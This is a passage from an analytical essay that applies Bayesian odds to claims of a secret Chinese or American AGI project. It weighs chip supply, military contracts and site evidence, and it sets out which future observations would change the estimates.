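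A secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 4% to 5% of China's total, which a determined government could arrange. A cluster of a million would take 36% to 50%, and China's AI companies, which are already short of chips, would certainly notice.

Using Chinese chips would make a secret cluster more conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. The chips cost $6.4 billion, and the computing equipment needs 170 megawatts. At those rates, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $7.9 billion and need about 210 megawatts. Epoch estimated the site's capacity partly from satellite images and its cooling equipment, so outside researchers can study large Chinese sites. The Inner Mongolia site is small by American standards. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, and reports that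 about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

China can't quickly close that gap by making more chips, because it lacks the fast memory they need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

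The Chinese military's published contracts include nothing on this scale. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 with a stated value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, and ranged from language models to self-driving vehicles. Spent entirely on a data centre like Horinger, that money would have bought about 6,800 H100-equivalents. But McFaul and colleagues could use only public notices, and a secret project would use classified contracts, so the records are weak evidence against one.

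More recent tenders suggest that the Chinese military, like the American one, relies on company technology. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, into military and police use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Jamestown's Sunny Cheung had studied several hundred military tenders from 2025. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders, but its own review of tenders and patents found that organisations linked to the military wanted and used Huawei chips.

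China also pursues AGI openly. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces the goal through plans published since 2017. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has had support from the city government and the science ministry since 2020, and a national plan from August 2025 sets AI targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. But in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and services and are not trying to achieve AGI. Johnson thinks they want both and expect each to help the other.

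The state-backed institutes don't seem to have much computing power by frontier standards. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two of them in Wuhan. One has trained a large general model with Huawei, and the other is building a simulator of an entire society. The city's AI computing centre reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, which equals about 400 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were due to reach the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s in 2025.

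The open institutes barely change the odds of a secret project. A government that openly funds AGI research has less need to hide that it wants AGI, but it could still hide its best results.

### Odds for the Beijing claim

The claim is that the complex conceals, or will conceal, an AGI project with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China has a secret project of that size anywhere, which is higher than the American figure because Chinese companies find it harder to refuse their government. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance such a project would be at this site, since the government could choose an existing data centre, a mine or another base. The starting probability is then 0.5%, or odds of about 1 to 200.

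| Step | Illustrative ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | 1 to 200 |
| Guards, tunnels and official silence | 1 to 1 | 1 to 200 |
| No visible sign of large-scale computing | 1 to 2 | 1 to 400 |
| China's chips and military contracts | 2 to 3 | 1 to 600 |

The guards and tunnels don't change the odds, because a command bunker would have them too. The lack of visible computing equipment is only moderate evidence, since the site was still under construction and Webster was not a specialist. The final odds of 1 to 600 mean a probability of just under 0.2%. For a cluster of a million chips, the last ratio should be more like 1 to 10, which would make the odds 1 to 4,000.

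The chance that China has a secret AI project of this size somewhere is much higher. The evidence about chips and contracts lowers it only from 5% to about 3%. The Beijing claim is improbable mostly because nothing connects such a project to this site.

### When missing evidence becomes proof

Webster conceded that there was no public evidence of large AI facilities, but added that if the Chinese Communist Party had a covert AGI programme, "it would seek to conceal any evidence". This fairly explains why the missing evidence isn't decisive, but it can't make the claim more likely, because searches would also find nothing if there were no programme.

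Suppose a search would find 30% of real projects and produce no false positives. It would find nothing 70% of the time if a real project exists, and every time if none does. The ratio of these two probabilities is 7 to 10, so an empty search lowers a starting probability of 2% to 1.4%. With perfect concealment the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the starting probability would stay at 2%, so even then an empty search can't raise it.

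Some people turn this mistake into a general rule. In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of a US congressional commission on China, said of Chinese AI that he assumed "their best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so (The Washington Times, 2025). That assumption may be sensible for military planners, who have to prepare for bad surprises, but it doesn't help estimate a probability, because no discovery could count against it.

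Missing information can be evidence when it would normally be available. UNN reports that Chinese websites carried no official mention of the Beijing site, which is unusual for such a large development, and that the site had no showrooms for selling flats. This is good evidence that the site is not a housing project. It doesn't help distinguish a bunker from a data centre, because the army would keep quiet about both.

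### One report, many copies

A search for the Beijing complex turns up many articles, most repeating the Financial Times report. A reader who treated the original and four retellings as independent, with each doubling the odds, would get a combined ratio of 32 to 1. The retellings add no new observations, so the correct ratio is still 2 to 1.

Errors can help show which articles are copies. UNN gives the area as more than 60 hectares, while AsiaNews (2025) gives 600, which matches the 1,500 acres in other accounts. UNN almost certainly converted the units incorrectly, since anyone who had measured the site from a satellite picture would have noticed a tenfold difference.

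Several named sources can also depend on one another, so the number of people who observed something for themselves matters more than the number of sources. Three American officials who have read the same intelligence report are closer to one witness than to three. Commercial satellite pictures are a separate source, because anyone can buy them and check.

### Swapping a strong claim for a weak one

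People often defend a bold claim by switching to a modest one. Someone says that the government has had AGI for years, hears the objections about chips and staff, and replies that the NSA has obviously used a model the public can't get. The reply is true, but it supports the claim of privileged access, which has odds of about 500 to 1. It barely changes the odds of a secret system, which are still about 1 to 300. The Beijing claim also has a modest version, that a modern command centre will contain powerful computers. It surely will, but that isn't evidence of an AGI project.

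The simplest defence is to write down the claim, including who built the system, how far ahead it is and since when, before looking at the evidence. If the claim later changes, it needs new starting odds and ratios.

Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they show that a secret superintelligence is very unlikely and then conclude that governments have no AI that the public lacks.

### What would change the odds

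The ratios below are also illustrative. Choosing such numbers before anything happens helps, because afterwards people are tempted to pick whichever ratio supports what they already believe. For an American secret system, the odds start at 1 to 300.

| Future observation | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated documents with dated test scores a year or more ahead of any company's | 300 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
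| Proof that a government system solved a famous mathematical problem before any company's model could | 100 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 50 more of the 1,000 best-known AI researchers than usual drop out of sight | 10 to 1 | 1 to 30 | 3% |
| Agencies stop buying company models, with no visible replacement | 5 to 1 | 1 to 60 | 2% |
| An official with a clearance testifies in public, without documents | 5 to 1 | 1 to 60 | 2% |
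| A 100-megawatt data centre appears on government land with no stated purpose | 3 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| A vague official remark or an anonymous post | 1 to 1 | 1 to 300 | 0.3% |
| Researchers trace nearly all the unaccounted-for chips | 2 to 3 | 1 to 450 | 0.2% |
| Another company's model finds serious flaws in classified networks | 2 to 3 | 1 to 450 | 0.2% |

The missing researchers get only 10 to 1 because a secretive start-up could have hired them. An unexplained data centre gets 3 to 1 because the government also needs computers for weapons research and for running company models on secret data. Testimony would get more than 5 to 1 if the witness described a feat that didn't depend on secret data.

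For the Beijing site, the odds start from 1 to 600.

| Future observation | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of AI servers going to the site in large numbers | 200 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A power supply above 200 megawatts, with cooling plant to match | 50 to 1 | 1 to 12 | 8% |
| Infrared images that show steady, unexplained heat through the winter | 10 to 1 | 1 to 60 | 2% |
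| More tunnels, guards or official silence | 1 to 1 | 1 to 600 | 0.2% |
| The finished site has only enough power for offices and a bunker | 1 to 10 | 1 to 6,000 | 0.02% |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several places to look for such signs, including infrared images, social media posts and suppliers' records. A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, so a supplier of cooling or electrical equipment might reveal a site even if its chips were smuggled. The paper warns that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to detect with these methods.

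Some evidence would suggest that China has secret AI without suggesting that the Beijing military complex houses it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. The developer might release it with little interference, ministries and trusted companies might get it first, or it might stay inside laboratories and ministries while the public hears only rumours. The third would become much more likely if a leading Chinese company stopped releasing better models while its computing power kept growing. This would hardly change the odds that the military complex houses the model, because the company could keep it in its existing data centres.

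Even a small hidden share of China's chips would be worth watching for, though it would probably produce results slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a treaty between the United States and China could account for 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculated that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage. That timeline applies to a future in which both governments let inspectors in and limit everyone else's progress, so it is only a loose guide to what a secret project could do now.

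Signs that have a common cause should count only once. If 50 extra researchers disappeared from public view, an unexplained data centre appeared and agencies stopped buying company models, the three ratios would multiply to 150 to 1 and bring the American odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. But the June memorandum lets agencies build their own AI in some cases. A government laboratory a few months old, with models no better than the companies', could produce all three signs. Before accepting the 33%, an investigator would have to find out when the laboratory started and how good its models were.
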